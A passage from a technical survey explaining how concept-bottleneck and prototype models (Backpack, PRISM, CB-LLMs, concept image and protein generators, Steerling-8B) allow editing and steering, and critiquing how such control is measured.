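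Performance on past records is a poor test of an edit like the one for asthma. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, so removing the effect makes the model less accurate on the records, even though the model becomes safer to use. This edit would score as harmful on the intervenability measure used for concept models.

#### How a removed effect comes back

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 7% of them died, compared with 12% of the others. Inhalers don't affect survival, but 80 of the asthma patients use one, as do 20 of the others. The model adds up risks in percentage points. The table shows its predictions after different edits.

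| Edit | Patient with asthma and an inhaler | Patient with neither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Give asthma the same value as no asthma | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Delete asthma from the data and retrain | 8.0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the retrained model has no asthma term, but 80 of the 100 inhaler users have asthma. The inhaler term therefore lowers the predicted risk by 3.9 points, which restores most of the original 5-point effect through a term that a doctor is less likely to question. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* found the same problem in images, where the model relied on "bamboo" after "forest" was removed. It is usually safer to keep the asthma input during training, so that its term captures the effect, and then edit the curve without retraining. But training may still have split the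 effect between asthma and inhalers, or stored part of it in a term for asthma and age together, so the user has to check those terms too.

The second row has a smaller problem. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a fuller account of GAM Changer, explains that the editor shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Zero therefore stands for the average, as with the rescaled "hat" score in the label-free model, so setting the term to zero also changes the prediction for people without asthma. The third row avoids this, but 12% may still be too low for an asthma patient who goes home without intensive treatment. The doctor can see from the sum exactly how each edit changes the prediction, but has to find the right value elsewhere.

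### Turning down one sense of a word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built a language model around a similar sum. Each word in its vocabulary has 16 *sense vectors*, which are the same in every text. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

```
oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ · C(xⱼ)ₗ          with every αₗᵢⱼ ≥ 0
scores for the next word = Eᵀ oᵢ
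```

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of word j, and E turns the sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A Transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, computes the weights α from the whole text. The senses specialise even though training gives them no labels. For "science", one sense raises the scores of words like "fiction" and "denial", and another raises those of "replication" and "citation".

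Sense 10 of many job titles encodes a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it gives "She" a score of +11.62 and "he" −11.39. A weight of 0.1 on this sense raises the score of "She" relative to "he" by 2.3, which multiplies the odds of "She" over "he" by ten. Setting sense 10 to zero removes exactly that factor. The weight depends on the text, so a user can't predict the size of the factor. But the weight can't be negative, so the sense always shifts the odds in the same direction.

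To measure the effect of such edits, the researchers used prompts with a single job title, such as "My CEO said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she":

```
bias = average of max( p(he)/p(she), p(she)/p(he) )
```

An unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack scored 4.34 before editing, 2.88 with sense 10 removed, and 2.16 when the researchers tuned the amount of removal for each job. Removing a "he minus she" direction from the job titles' vectors in an ordinary Transformer only lowered its score from 7.02 to 6.72. The researchers could not explain why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

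These results are encouraging, but the setting is simple, and the remaining bias shows that sense 10 doesn't account for all of the bias. Sense 10 also affects words other than pronouns. For "nurse", it gives its highest score (+12.21) to "professional", and for "developer" it pushes down "corruption" and "HR" as well as "she". Removing it therefore has side effects that the bias score doesn't measure.

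#### Steering toward a topic

The same sum lets a user strengthen senses. For each of 17 topics, Hewitt and colleagues found the senses that most raised the probability of words such as "sports" and multiplied their weights by up to 3.3, reducing the multiplier as the topic appeared in the text. They compared this with PPLM, a slower method that adjusts an ordinary Transformer's internal values while it generates text. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts resemble human writing, with 1 as the best score.

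| Method | Texts on the chosen topic | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, no control | 7.4% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium control | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest control | 35.3% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, no control | 6.8% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, medium PPLM | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong PPLM | 37.7% | 0.41 |

At similar levels of success, the quality of the Backpack's writing fell much less. But even at the strongest setting, almost two-thirds of the texts were not on the intended topic.

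The researchers also edited facts. When they replaced "Apple" with "HP" in the senses of "MacBook", the model wrote about the MacBook as if HP made it. They present this only as an illustration, with a few sample texts.

#### Size and later work

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and 124 million of them belong to the Transformer that sets the weight of each sense. A user can read what each sense contributes, but not why a sense gets a high weight in a particular sentence. The model predicted text about as well as a Transformer with 124 million parameters, but took about 1.4 times as long to run and did worse on a test of English grammar.

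Hewitt and colleagues did not know whether the design would work at larger sizes or in languages where single tokens carry less information about a word's meaning. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) tested the second case with a model that reads Chinese one character at a time. The paper again traced some gender bias to particular senses and reduced the bias by editing those senses. It is still unknown whether Backpacks work at larger sizes, although a related design has since reached 1.6 billion parameters.

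### Prototypes in a language model

That design is PRISM, which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *Prototype Language Models*. It brings prototypes to text. Just before the output, an ordinary Transformer represents the text so far as a vector z. PRISM compares z with thousands of learned prototypes, keeps the most similar ones and splits the prediction into their contributions and a remainder:

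```
scores for the next word = W·r + Σᵢ aᵢ · (W·pᵢ)        with every aᵢ ≥ 0
```

Here aᵢ is the similarity of prototype pᵢ to z, W turns a vector into word scores, and r is whatever the prototypes don't explain. W·pᵢ is the same in every text, so a user can list the words whose scores a prototype raises. Steerling-8B's concept layer also adds its contributions to the output.

In one test, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 49.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for an ordinary model of the same size. With a different training dataset, it scored 2.4 points lower than the ordinary model.

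PRISM also shows that the terms of an exact sum can be hard to interpret. In small models trained on children's stories, the researchers switched off the losses that keep prototypes close to real examples from the training text. The sum remained exact, and the model predicted text slightly better. But when the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most now favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With the losses switched on, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The readable prototypes came from these losses, which the formula doesn't require. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well, because they stayed much further from real examples than prototypes trained together with the whole model.

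#### Suppressing sexual content

Ley and colleagues have measured control through PRISM as well as describing it. They flagged 86 of 16,384 prototypes whose favoured words matched a list of sexual terms, and pushed against them at every step:

```
change in scores = α · Σ (over flagged prototypes) ãᵢ · (W·pᵢ)        with α = −5
```

Here ãᵢ is the prototype's similarity to the current text, whether or not the model was using that prototype. An α of −1 would cancel the contribution of a prototype in use, so −5 does much more than remove it. At −20, the writing broke down.

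A language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, written with and without suppression, on a scale from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (explicit). With suppression, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the rating for writing quality stayed at about 1 out of 2.

| Rating without suppression | Texts | Rated 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 |
| 2 | 555 | 475 |

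None of the 555 explicit texts kept a rating of 2, so suppression worked on the worst cases. But those texts account for only about 4% of the fall in the average rating, and nearly all of it comes from texts rated 1, a category that includes clinical and policy discussion of sexuality as well as mild innuendo. Someone who wanted to block pornography but keep sex education might see much of this fall as damage. The keyword list also caught prototypes for general language about gender, such as one that favours "woman", "male" and "transgender". The ratings cover only sexual content and writing quality, so they don't measure whether the model also wrote less about women or transgender people.

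In another experiment, Ley and colleagues let a trained program choose the edits. For each of four multiple-choice tests, they used the training questions to teach a small *controller* to raise or lower the contributions of active prototypes. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for a similar controller on a sparse autoencoder. In one question about what a light bulb produces besides light, the controller turned down a prototype for colours and turned up prototypes for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The controllers gave no consistent gain on questions with only two options. The experiment shows that the prototypes hold useful information, but it does not show that a person could choose the right edits by reading the prototypes' names.

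### What happens after the next word

In the table above, 2,060 texts rated 0 without suppression got a higher rating with it. Suppression may have added sexual content only indirectly, because the prompts invited such content and, once the edit changes one word, the model continues from a different text. The formula gives the exact change in the score of each possible next word, but only when the preceding text is held fixed.

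An edit can even backfire this way. Suppose a story can continue with "clinic" (80% probability) or "bar" (20%), and becomes explicit 1% of the time after "clinic" and 10% of the time after "bar". Overall, 2.8% of stories become explicit. A prototype for sexual health adds 1 to the score for "clinic" and nothing to the score for "bar". Removing it lowers the probability of "clinic" to about 60%, as the sum predicts. But the share of explicit stories rises to about 4.6%, unless the edit also makes the later text less explicit.

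The same limit applies to the Backpack. Editing a sense vector leaves the weights α unchanged for a given text, but once the model writes a different word, the Transformer computes new weights from the new text. A user can calculate the edit's effect on the next word from the sense vectors and weights, but has to generate many complete texts to learn how it affects the writing as a whole.

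## Concept layers in image and text generators

Someone who has generated many complete texts still has to judge whether the edit worked. They can check the label for a bird photograph against the true species, but a sports story or a smiling face has no single right answer.

Suppose a user turns on "smiling" in an image generator that has just produced a picture of a woman. The new image may show the same woman smiling, a different woman smiling, or a distorted face with too many teeth. A program that only detects smiles would count all three as successes. Researchers therefore need separate scores for whether the concept is present, whether the output is still good, and how much else changed.

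*MidSteer* (2026) compares ways of steering image generators from "horse" to "motorcycle". Every method replaced the horses, but two older methods failed when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle. One of them also failed on cows and changed pictures of dogs more than the other methods did. Presence scores from horse prompts alone would have missed these failures, since they would have been about equal for all the methods.

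### Named concepts inside an image generator

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) put a concept layer inside three kinds of image generator: GANs, which learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones; variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images and rebuild them; and diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step.

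As in a concept embedding model, each named concept has a vector that depends on its predicted probability. Nobody can list every property of a face, so an extra vector without a name, w₀, carries the rest:

```
image      = decoder(w₁, …, wₖ, w₀)

total loss = L_task + α · L_C + β · L_orth
L_orth     = average over named concepts of |cos(wᵢ, w₀)|
```

L_task is the generator's ordinary loss. The user edits a concept by setting its probability to 1 or 0, and the decoder then generates the image again.

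Like the unnamed activations in a hybrid classifier, w₀ is a side channel. If it also encodes the smile, the decoder can ignore the edit. The orthogonality loss, L_orth, discourages this by pushing w₀ toward a right angle with each named vector, where the cosine is zero. But vectors at right angles can still hold the same information. Let s be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other:

```
w_smile = (s, 0)
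w₀      = (0, s)
```

The cosine between the two vectors is zero for every face, yet both encode the smile. When a user edits the first vector, the second still encodes the old expression.

To test control, the researchers trained a classifier for each concept that was at least 98% accurate on real images. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier did not detect it. They then turned the concept on, regenerated the images and counted how often the classifier detected it. The table compares each concept model with the better of the ordinary methods they tested for that kind of generator.

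| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Best ordinary GAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Best ordinary diffusion | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

The paper describes these gains as up to tenfold, but even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the edits. Success varied a lot between concepts. In the face GAN, turning on "male" worked 53.7% of the time and "smiling" 25.8%. "Mouth open" worked only 8.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in an ordinary GAN.

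The face GAN's success rate fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, to 11.0% without the concept loss, and to 16.5% without the side channel w₀. The last drop is surprising because a side channel usually makes a classifier respond less to edits. Without w₀, the named vectors may have had to encode everything else about the face as well, or the judge may have been unable to recognise concepts in the poorer images.

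Image quality suffered without w₀. FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose to 44.1. With w₀, the concept layer hardly changed FID, which went from 9.0 to 9.1 for one GAN, 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model and 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. But the researchers computed FID on random samples, so it doesn't measure whether an edit spoils an image.

Ismail and colleagues did not score what else each edit changed. They show sample faces that look much the same apart from the edited concept, but selected examples can't establish how often this happens. One result suggests that side effects may have raised the scores. When the researchers turned on five facial concepts at once instead of one, the average success rate rose from 29.3% to 36.0% for the concept GAN and from 7.5% to 55.0% for an ordinary GAN. Smiling, open mouths and high cheekbones tend to occur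 together, so an edit to one may produce another, and the test would count both as successes.

### Adding the layer to a finished generator

Training a generator from scratch is expensive, and this design also needs concept labels, though labeling about 20% of the face images was enough to match the result of labeling all of them. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead adds concepts to an already trained generator. Its *concept-bottleneck autoencoder* (CB-AE) converts the generator's internal values z into concept values and an unnamed remainder, then rebuilds z from them. A user edits a concept value before the CB-AE rebuilds z, and the original generator produces an image from the result.

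The paper's lighter alternative, a *concept controller*, only predicts the concepts from z. The generator doesn't use these predictions, so overwriting one would have no effect. Instead, a program changes z in whatever direction raises the prediction:

```
new z = z + η · (gradient of the predicted score for "smiling")
```

Here η sets the size of the step. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies the controller to molecules, notes that adversarial attacks inspired this procedure. Such attacks alter an input until a classifier gives the wrong answer, often without changing anything a person would notice. The controller could fail the same way, by raising its own prediction of a smile while the face stays serious. Its predictions therefore can't show that the edit worked, and a separate judge has to examine the image.

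The CB-AE paper used image classifiers to score its results and checked the classifiers against people, which makes the scores more credible. It reports an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work, with training 4 to 15 times faster. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the researchers could not reproduce the published results of Ismail and colleagues from the released code. They also did not measure side effects.

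### Classifying text with named neurons

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) brought concept layers to text, first for classification. The researchers gave ChatGPT a few sample concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and asked it to list many more. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, scored every review against every concept. They trained one neuron per concept to match these scores, and a linear layer then predicted the class. They set negative activations to zero, so switching a neuron off removed its contribution, whereas a score of zero in the label-free image models meant "average".

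Before training the neurons, Sun and colleagues "correct" the concept scores by setting a score to zero if the concept and the review belong to different classes. This raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary model's 97.8%. But it also makes the concept labels depend on the review's class, which the model is supposed to predict. A positive review that calls a restaurant "overpriced but wonderful" gets a zero for "overpriced", because it belongs to the negative class. The "overpriced" neuron can therefore learn to detect bad reviews that mention prices, much as VLG-CBM's concepts could become detectors for a species.

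When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" neuron, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 79% of these reviews as describing something overpriced, so the edit mostly affected the reviews it should. The other 564 may be labeling mistakes, or the neuron may respond to more than price. The test doesn't count the reviews that complained about prices and stayed negative.

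### Writing text with named neurons

A few concepts can be enough to classify a review, but not to write one. For generation, Sun and colleagues therefore placed a layer of unnamed neurons beside the named ones, after the main body of Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. A linear layer combines the two:

```
scores for the next word = W_named · a + W_unnamed · u
```

Here, a holds the named activations and u holds the unnamed ones. The concepts are the labels of the training texts, such as "sports" and "business" for news. A concept loss trains each named neuron to detect its topic, and the usual next-word loss trains the whole model.

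Neither of these two losses makes the model use the "sports" neuron for writing. Both layers read the same internal values from Llama, and knowing the topic helps to predict the next word, so the unnamed neurons will learn the topic too. A further loss makes this more likely. It keeps the named neurons easy to read by penalising large weights in W_named but not in W_unnamed, so the model incurs a smaller penalty when it uses topic information through the unnamed neurons.

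Their remedy is adversarial training. A small linear classifier tries to work out the topic from u, while the unnamed layer learns to make it guess:

```
classifier:     minimise the cross-entropy between p and the true topic
unnamed layer:  minimise Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

p = the classifier's probabilities for the topics, given u
```

With four topics, the second sum is about −0.17 when the classifier gives one topic 97% and the others 1% each. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every topic gets 25%. The unnamed layer learns to remove any information about the topic that the classifier detects. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

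This targets information more directly than the orthogonality loss does. In the example with w_smile and w₀, a linear classifier would easily detect the smile in w₀. It could still miss a topic that u encodes nonlinearly, but the layer that scores the next word is also linear, so it can't easily use that information either.

To measure steerability, Sun and colleagues set the chosen neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model write 100 tokens (words or parts of words) without a prompt. A RoBERTa text classifier they had fine-tuned judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The chance column below assumes that all classes are equally common.

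| Training texts | Chance | Without adversarial training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 concepts | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 concepts | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News, 4 concepts | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 concepts | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The encyclopedia model shows that a model can be highly transparent but hard to control. Without adversarial training, its named neurons identified a text's topic correctly 99.3% of the time, but setting them produced the chosen topic only 21% of the time. With adversarial training, setting them worked 76% of the time, while detection accuracy was almost unchanged at 99.2%, so a user could not have learned which model was easier to control just by reading the neurons.

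The loss in fluency varied. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| Training texts | Without adversarial training | With it | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

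Adversarial training nearly doubled perplexity on film reviews but raised it by only 2% to 7% elsewhere. The concept layer itself often raised it more, as the Yelp figures show. Sun and colleagues also built concept models from Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. Across all three base models, the concept version had higher perplexity than the ordinary one in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 7% to 152%. They consider these differences small because clearly broken text can reach about 500, but a doubling still suggests that the writing changed.

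Steering worked less consistently on the other base models. Mistral-7B produced the chosen news topic only 62% of the time, compared with 90% for Llama2-13B. The tests also used only one high setting, so they don't show whether a smaller value would have a milder effect. Sun and colleagues don't give a steerability score for the ordinary model either, although a user could simply ask a language model to write about sport. Bhalla and colleagues found that asking worked better than editing in the models they tested.

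In a chatbot experiment closer to practical use, two neurons detected whether a user's request was harmful, and two others set whether the reply was benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. Anyone who can edit the second pair of neurons can also choose toxic replies.

### Proteins, where a formula can check the edit

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so a language model can learn to fill in missing letters as it would missing words. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) trained such models with 718 concepts. Most are annotations such as species or biological function, but software can compute 14 of them directly from the letters, so researchers don't need a classifier to check whether an edit to one of those 14 worked.

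The model again has an unnamed part and an orthogonality loss. But each concept now has one fixed vector eᵢ, which the model multiplies by the concept's value, and a linear layer turns the result into letter scores. The direct effect of an edit is therefore the same for every protein, given the size of the change:

```
change in letter scores = (new cᵢ − predicted ĉᵢ) · W · eᵢ
```

This makes some failures visible in advance. When the researchers deliberately scaled one concept badly during training, its weights were close to zero, and editing it had no effect.

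To edit a protein, the program hides the 5% of letters that most oppose the desired change, sets the concept to its minimum or maximum, and lets the model fill them in. The property changed in the intended direction almost every time, over 15 percentage points more often than in two designs that took concepts as extra inputs. When the researchers edited electric charge and hydropathy (how strongly a protein repels water) one after the other, both changed as intended in 94% of cases.

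A random change would probably move a single property in the intended direction more often than the 50% that the paper assumes. The researchers tried to raise properties in proteins with the lowest values and lower them in proteins with the highest, and extreme values tend to move back toward the average after almost any change. They tested the rival models the same way, so the comparison between designs still holds. The direction of a change also doesn't show its size. In a smaller test on 50 proteins, the average shift was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is modest but not surprising when 95% of the letters stay fixed.

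Ismail and colleagues also measured side effects, by recomputing all 14 properties after each edit. The properties rose and fell together much as they do in natural proteins, while the rival models produced quite different patterns. Some side effects are unavoidable because the definitions overlap. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids and an edit replaces one glycine with phenylalanine:

| Property | Amino acids it counts | Change |
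|---|---|---|
| Aromaticity | F, W, Y | +1 point |
| Helix fraction | V, I, Y, F, W, L | +1 point |
| Turn fraction | N, P, G, S | −1 point |

No model could make this replacement without changing all three. A fair test of specificity would have to separate these unavoidable changes from those a better edit could avoid.

The formulas also expose mistakes in what the model learned. Tryptophan is the heaviest amino acid, but the model gave it a negative weight for molecular weight, probably because of biases in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that some concept information can remain in the unnamed part.

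In a more practical test, they redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, to make it less water-repellent by changing at most five letters. Only LaMBO-2, a rival model they had trained specifically for this property, did better than theirs. The drop in water repellence can be confirmed with a formula, but checking whether the antibody still binds its target requires laboratory work.

Models with up to three billion parameters predicted letters better than the smallest model, which had 24 million, but responded no better to edits. Control may not improve with scale in designs such as Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues, either.

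### How the judge affects the score

The number of concepts with a control score is often much smaller than the number in the model:

| Study | Concepts in the model | Concepts with a control score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues, images | 8 to 155 | Up to 40 | Image classifiers |
| Sun and colleagues, writing | 2 to 14 | All | A text classifier |
| Ismail and colleagues, proteins | 718 | 14 | Formulas |

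The measured success rate can depend heavily on whether classifiers or people judge the edits. In the classifier test, turning on "male" in the face VAE worked 14% of the time, and turning on "smiling" worked 19% of the time. When the researchers checked 50 edited samples themselves, they judged that the images matched the edited concepts 87% of the time. The classifier test used only images that initially lacked the concept, but the paper does not explain why the gap is so large.

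Classifiers can also overstate control. The image classifiers may be wrong on up to 2% of real images, and perhaps more often on generated ones. Such errors hardly affect a score of 25%, but they could account for all of the ordinary VAE's 1.2% score on birds. Ratios like "ten times better" are therefore unreliable when the weaker method scores close to zero.

A topic classifier has a different weakness, which is that if it has to choose among four news topics, it will assign one even to a recipe or nonsense. Setting the "sports" neuron to 100 directly raises the scores of sports words, and a string of those words may be enough for a classifier trained only on real articles to label the text as sports.

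A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. In one image experiment, Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels for the painters Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade in the training data. Turning on the "Kinkade" concept then produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh. A classifier trained on the same swapped labels would have counted those pictures as successes.

Language models are more flexible judges, but their scores depend on the instructions. The judge in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) rates how clearly a concept is present while ignoring grammar, coherence and fluency. This is sensible if researchers score quality separately, but the rating is misleading on its own. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives its judge a separate label for corrupted text. This judge agreed with a human annotator 94% of the time, though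 the check included only 26 texts related to the target concept.

Separate scores for a concept's presence and the writing's quality matter because raising one often lowers the other. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that when methods for steering language models succeeded in adding a concept, the writing became much less fluent and followed instructions less well. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Mancelle-3B expressed requested concepts about as strongly as two ordinary models given only a prompt. Its concept scores were about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, which was within the margin of error. But when the researchers combined the judge's scores into one, Mancelle scored 0.51 and 0.43 lower than the two models.

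## Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts, compared with 2 to 14 in the text generators that Sun and colleagues built. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B and trained its concept layer together with the rest of the model from the start.

Steerling generates text by *diffusion*. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions, fills in the one where its prediction has the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is full, then moves to the next block. For each blank position, it computes a score for every possible word, and the concept layer comes just before this scoring step.

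### Three parts of every word score

For each blank position, a Transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to its output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

```
h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢ · Kᵢ       known concepts (33,732, with names)
û = Σⱼ uⱼ · Uⱼ       unknown concepts (101,196, without names)
ε = h − k̂ − û        residual
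```

Here kᵢ is between 0 and 1 and indicates how clearly the model detects concept i, and Kᵢ is a vector that stays the same in every text. Unknown concepts work the same way, but the model forms them during training without any labels. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every word y splits too:

```
score for y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y
```

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6. The concept "football", detected at 0.8, contributes 2.4 of that. The other known concepts contribute 0.6, the unknown concepts 2.5 and the residual 0.5. If a user overwrites the 0.8 with 0 and nothing else changes, the score falls to 3.6.

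The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains, so it would be just as exact with a layer of 33,732 meaningless vectors. For the same reason, the residual has to keep its old value during an edit. If the program recomputed ε after the user removed "football", ε would grow by exactly the amount removed, and the score would go back to 6.

### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough to cover a language model's training text, so they built one, called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with the resulting concepts. About 38% of the concepts concern science, 15%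 technology and 8% medicine.

Human annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept, and in 55% of their responses they said that the words formed a recognisable idea. Other annotators then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and human-written names averaged 3.50. These results are good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but they aren't evidence about the model's own variables, which could still come to represent something else during training.

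The labels apply to whole passages, so training can't tell the model which word expresses "football". The concept loss only asks whether the model detected the concept somewhere in the passage:

```
probability for the passage = 1 − Π (1 − k at each blank position)
```

If k is 0.5 at two positions and 0 everywhere else, the passage gets 0.75.

### Keeping the named and unnamed parts apart

The unknown concepts are a side channel with three times as many entries as the named list. If they also encode football, a user who turns down "football" will remove only part of the football information.

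Two losses work against this. A reconstruction loss trains û to match whatever the true known concepts leave out of h. The *independence loss* penalises any linear relation between the two parts:

```
L_indep  ∝  Σ over all pairs (a, b) of  covariance(k̂_a, û_b)²
```

The independence loss is stricter than the orthogonality loss in the image generators, which did not penalize the duplicated smile in (s, 0) and (0, s). If half the faces smile, the covariance between the two copies of s is 1, so the independence loss would penalize the duplicate. Like Sun and colleagues' linear classifier, it can still miss relations that aren't linear. If a known value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unknown value is its square, the covariance is zero, even though the known value determines the unknown one. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear.

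The loss stayed low for most of pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) and then rose sharply in the last third. By then the model had to fill in texts that were mostly blank, and it relied less on true labels.

Those true labels are the defence against the leakage that joint training rewards. For part of the training, the program builds k̂ from them instead of from the model's own kᵢ:

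```
with probability α:   k̂ = Σᵢ (true label)ᵢ · Kᵢ
otherwise:            k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢ · Kᵢ
```

With α = 1, this would be independent training, in which a model doesn't learn to work from its own predictions. Madsen and colleagues therefore lowered α from 1 to 0.5 over the first half of pretraining.

In a smaller model, lowering α to 0 didn't hurt language scores, but it did reduce *concept alignment*, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words that a concept's vector favours match the concept's name. Alignment stalled near 2.6 with α = 0 and reached about 3.7 with α = 0.5.

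During mid-training, a shorter second stage on a different mix of text, α did fall to 0, so the language loss could again create leaks. Alignment held at 3.77, which is reassuring about the vectors Kᵢ. But alignment doesn't involve the detected values kᵢ, so it would stay the same even if the value for "sports" also rose whenever a text mentioned men. The other three interpretability measures in the paper wouldn't isolate such a leak either.

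### What a concept contribution of 0.876 includes

Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, although it has no names or structure, because a model trained without it performed worse. That model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, levelled off at about 31% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. The model without a residual also predicted text much worse throughout. The researchers switched the residual off at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% in mid-training, to make the model depend on it less.

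They then measured how much of each word score bypasses the residual:

```
concept contribution = (|known part| + |unknown part|) / (|known part| + |unknown part| + |residual part|)
```

After mid-training, this came to 0.876. The numerator includes unknown concepts as well as named ones, so the figure doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88% of the output. For example, if named concepts contributed 0.5 to a score, unknown concepts 3 and the residual 0.5, the result would be 0.875, but named concepts would account for only an eighth of the total. The paper gives a single figure for both kinds, so it is unclear how much of the output comes from concepts a person can read.

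### Steering from the earlier layers

Since the split is exact, the obvious way to steer would be to write a higher value for "football" into the concept layer and calculate the effect on each word. Madsen and colleagues do something else. They take the concept's vector, scale it to length 1, and add it to the hidden states in earlier layers:

```
e_c = K_c / ‖K_c‖
hidden state ← hidden state + γ · e_c      (blank positions, every layer from a chosen one onward)

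γ = τ / (the most that e_c adds to any word's score)
```

The last line makes the strength comparable between concepts. If a direction adds at most 0.5 to any word's score and the target τ is 5, then γ is 10.

This resembles the way researchers steer opaque models, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters rather than a later estimate. But users lose the design's main advantage, the ability to work out an edit's result from the sum, because the remaining layers transform the pushed hidden state before it reaches the output and each of them gets another push. The paper still describes steering as a "closed-form edit" on a concept's term in the word score, which would be true of an edit in the concept layer but isn't true of this method.

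Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* criticises activation patching in opaque models because patching in two directions at once may not produce the sum of their effects. Steerling can have the same problem, because it steers toward several concepts by adding their vectors together, and later layers can mix those vectors.

To suppress a concept, the program pushes in the opposite direction and also lowers the scores of the words that the concept favours:

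```
score for word v ← score for v − s · max(0, W_v · e_c)
```

The max keeps the subtraction from raising any word's score. A concept's direction lowers some words' scores, so subtracting the direction in full raises them. For example, subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" in full raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". With the max, those scores don't change.

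This second step works like a weighted list of discouraged words. For a given s, it penalizes "publisher" by the same amount in an article about journals as in one about video games. At the model's release in February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presented concept steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. Suppression would matter a great deal for that use, but Madsen and colleagues report steering scores only for pushing text toward a concept.

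### The pretrained model did not steer reliably

To get those scores, the researchers picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Another language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. In the "prompted" condition, the researchers put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt.

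| Pretrained model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse, so prompting did better overall. Most of the quality gap arose because prompting improved the text. Text without steering scored 1.108 for quality. Steering lowered that score by only 0.136, while prompting raised it by 0.480, perhaps because this model writes better when it has a topic.

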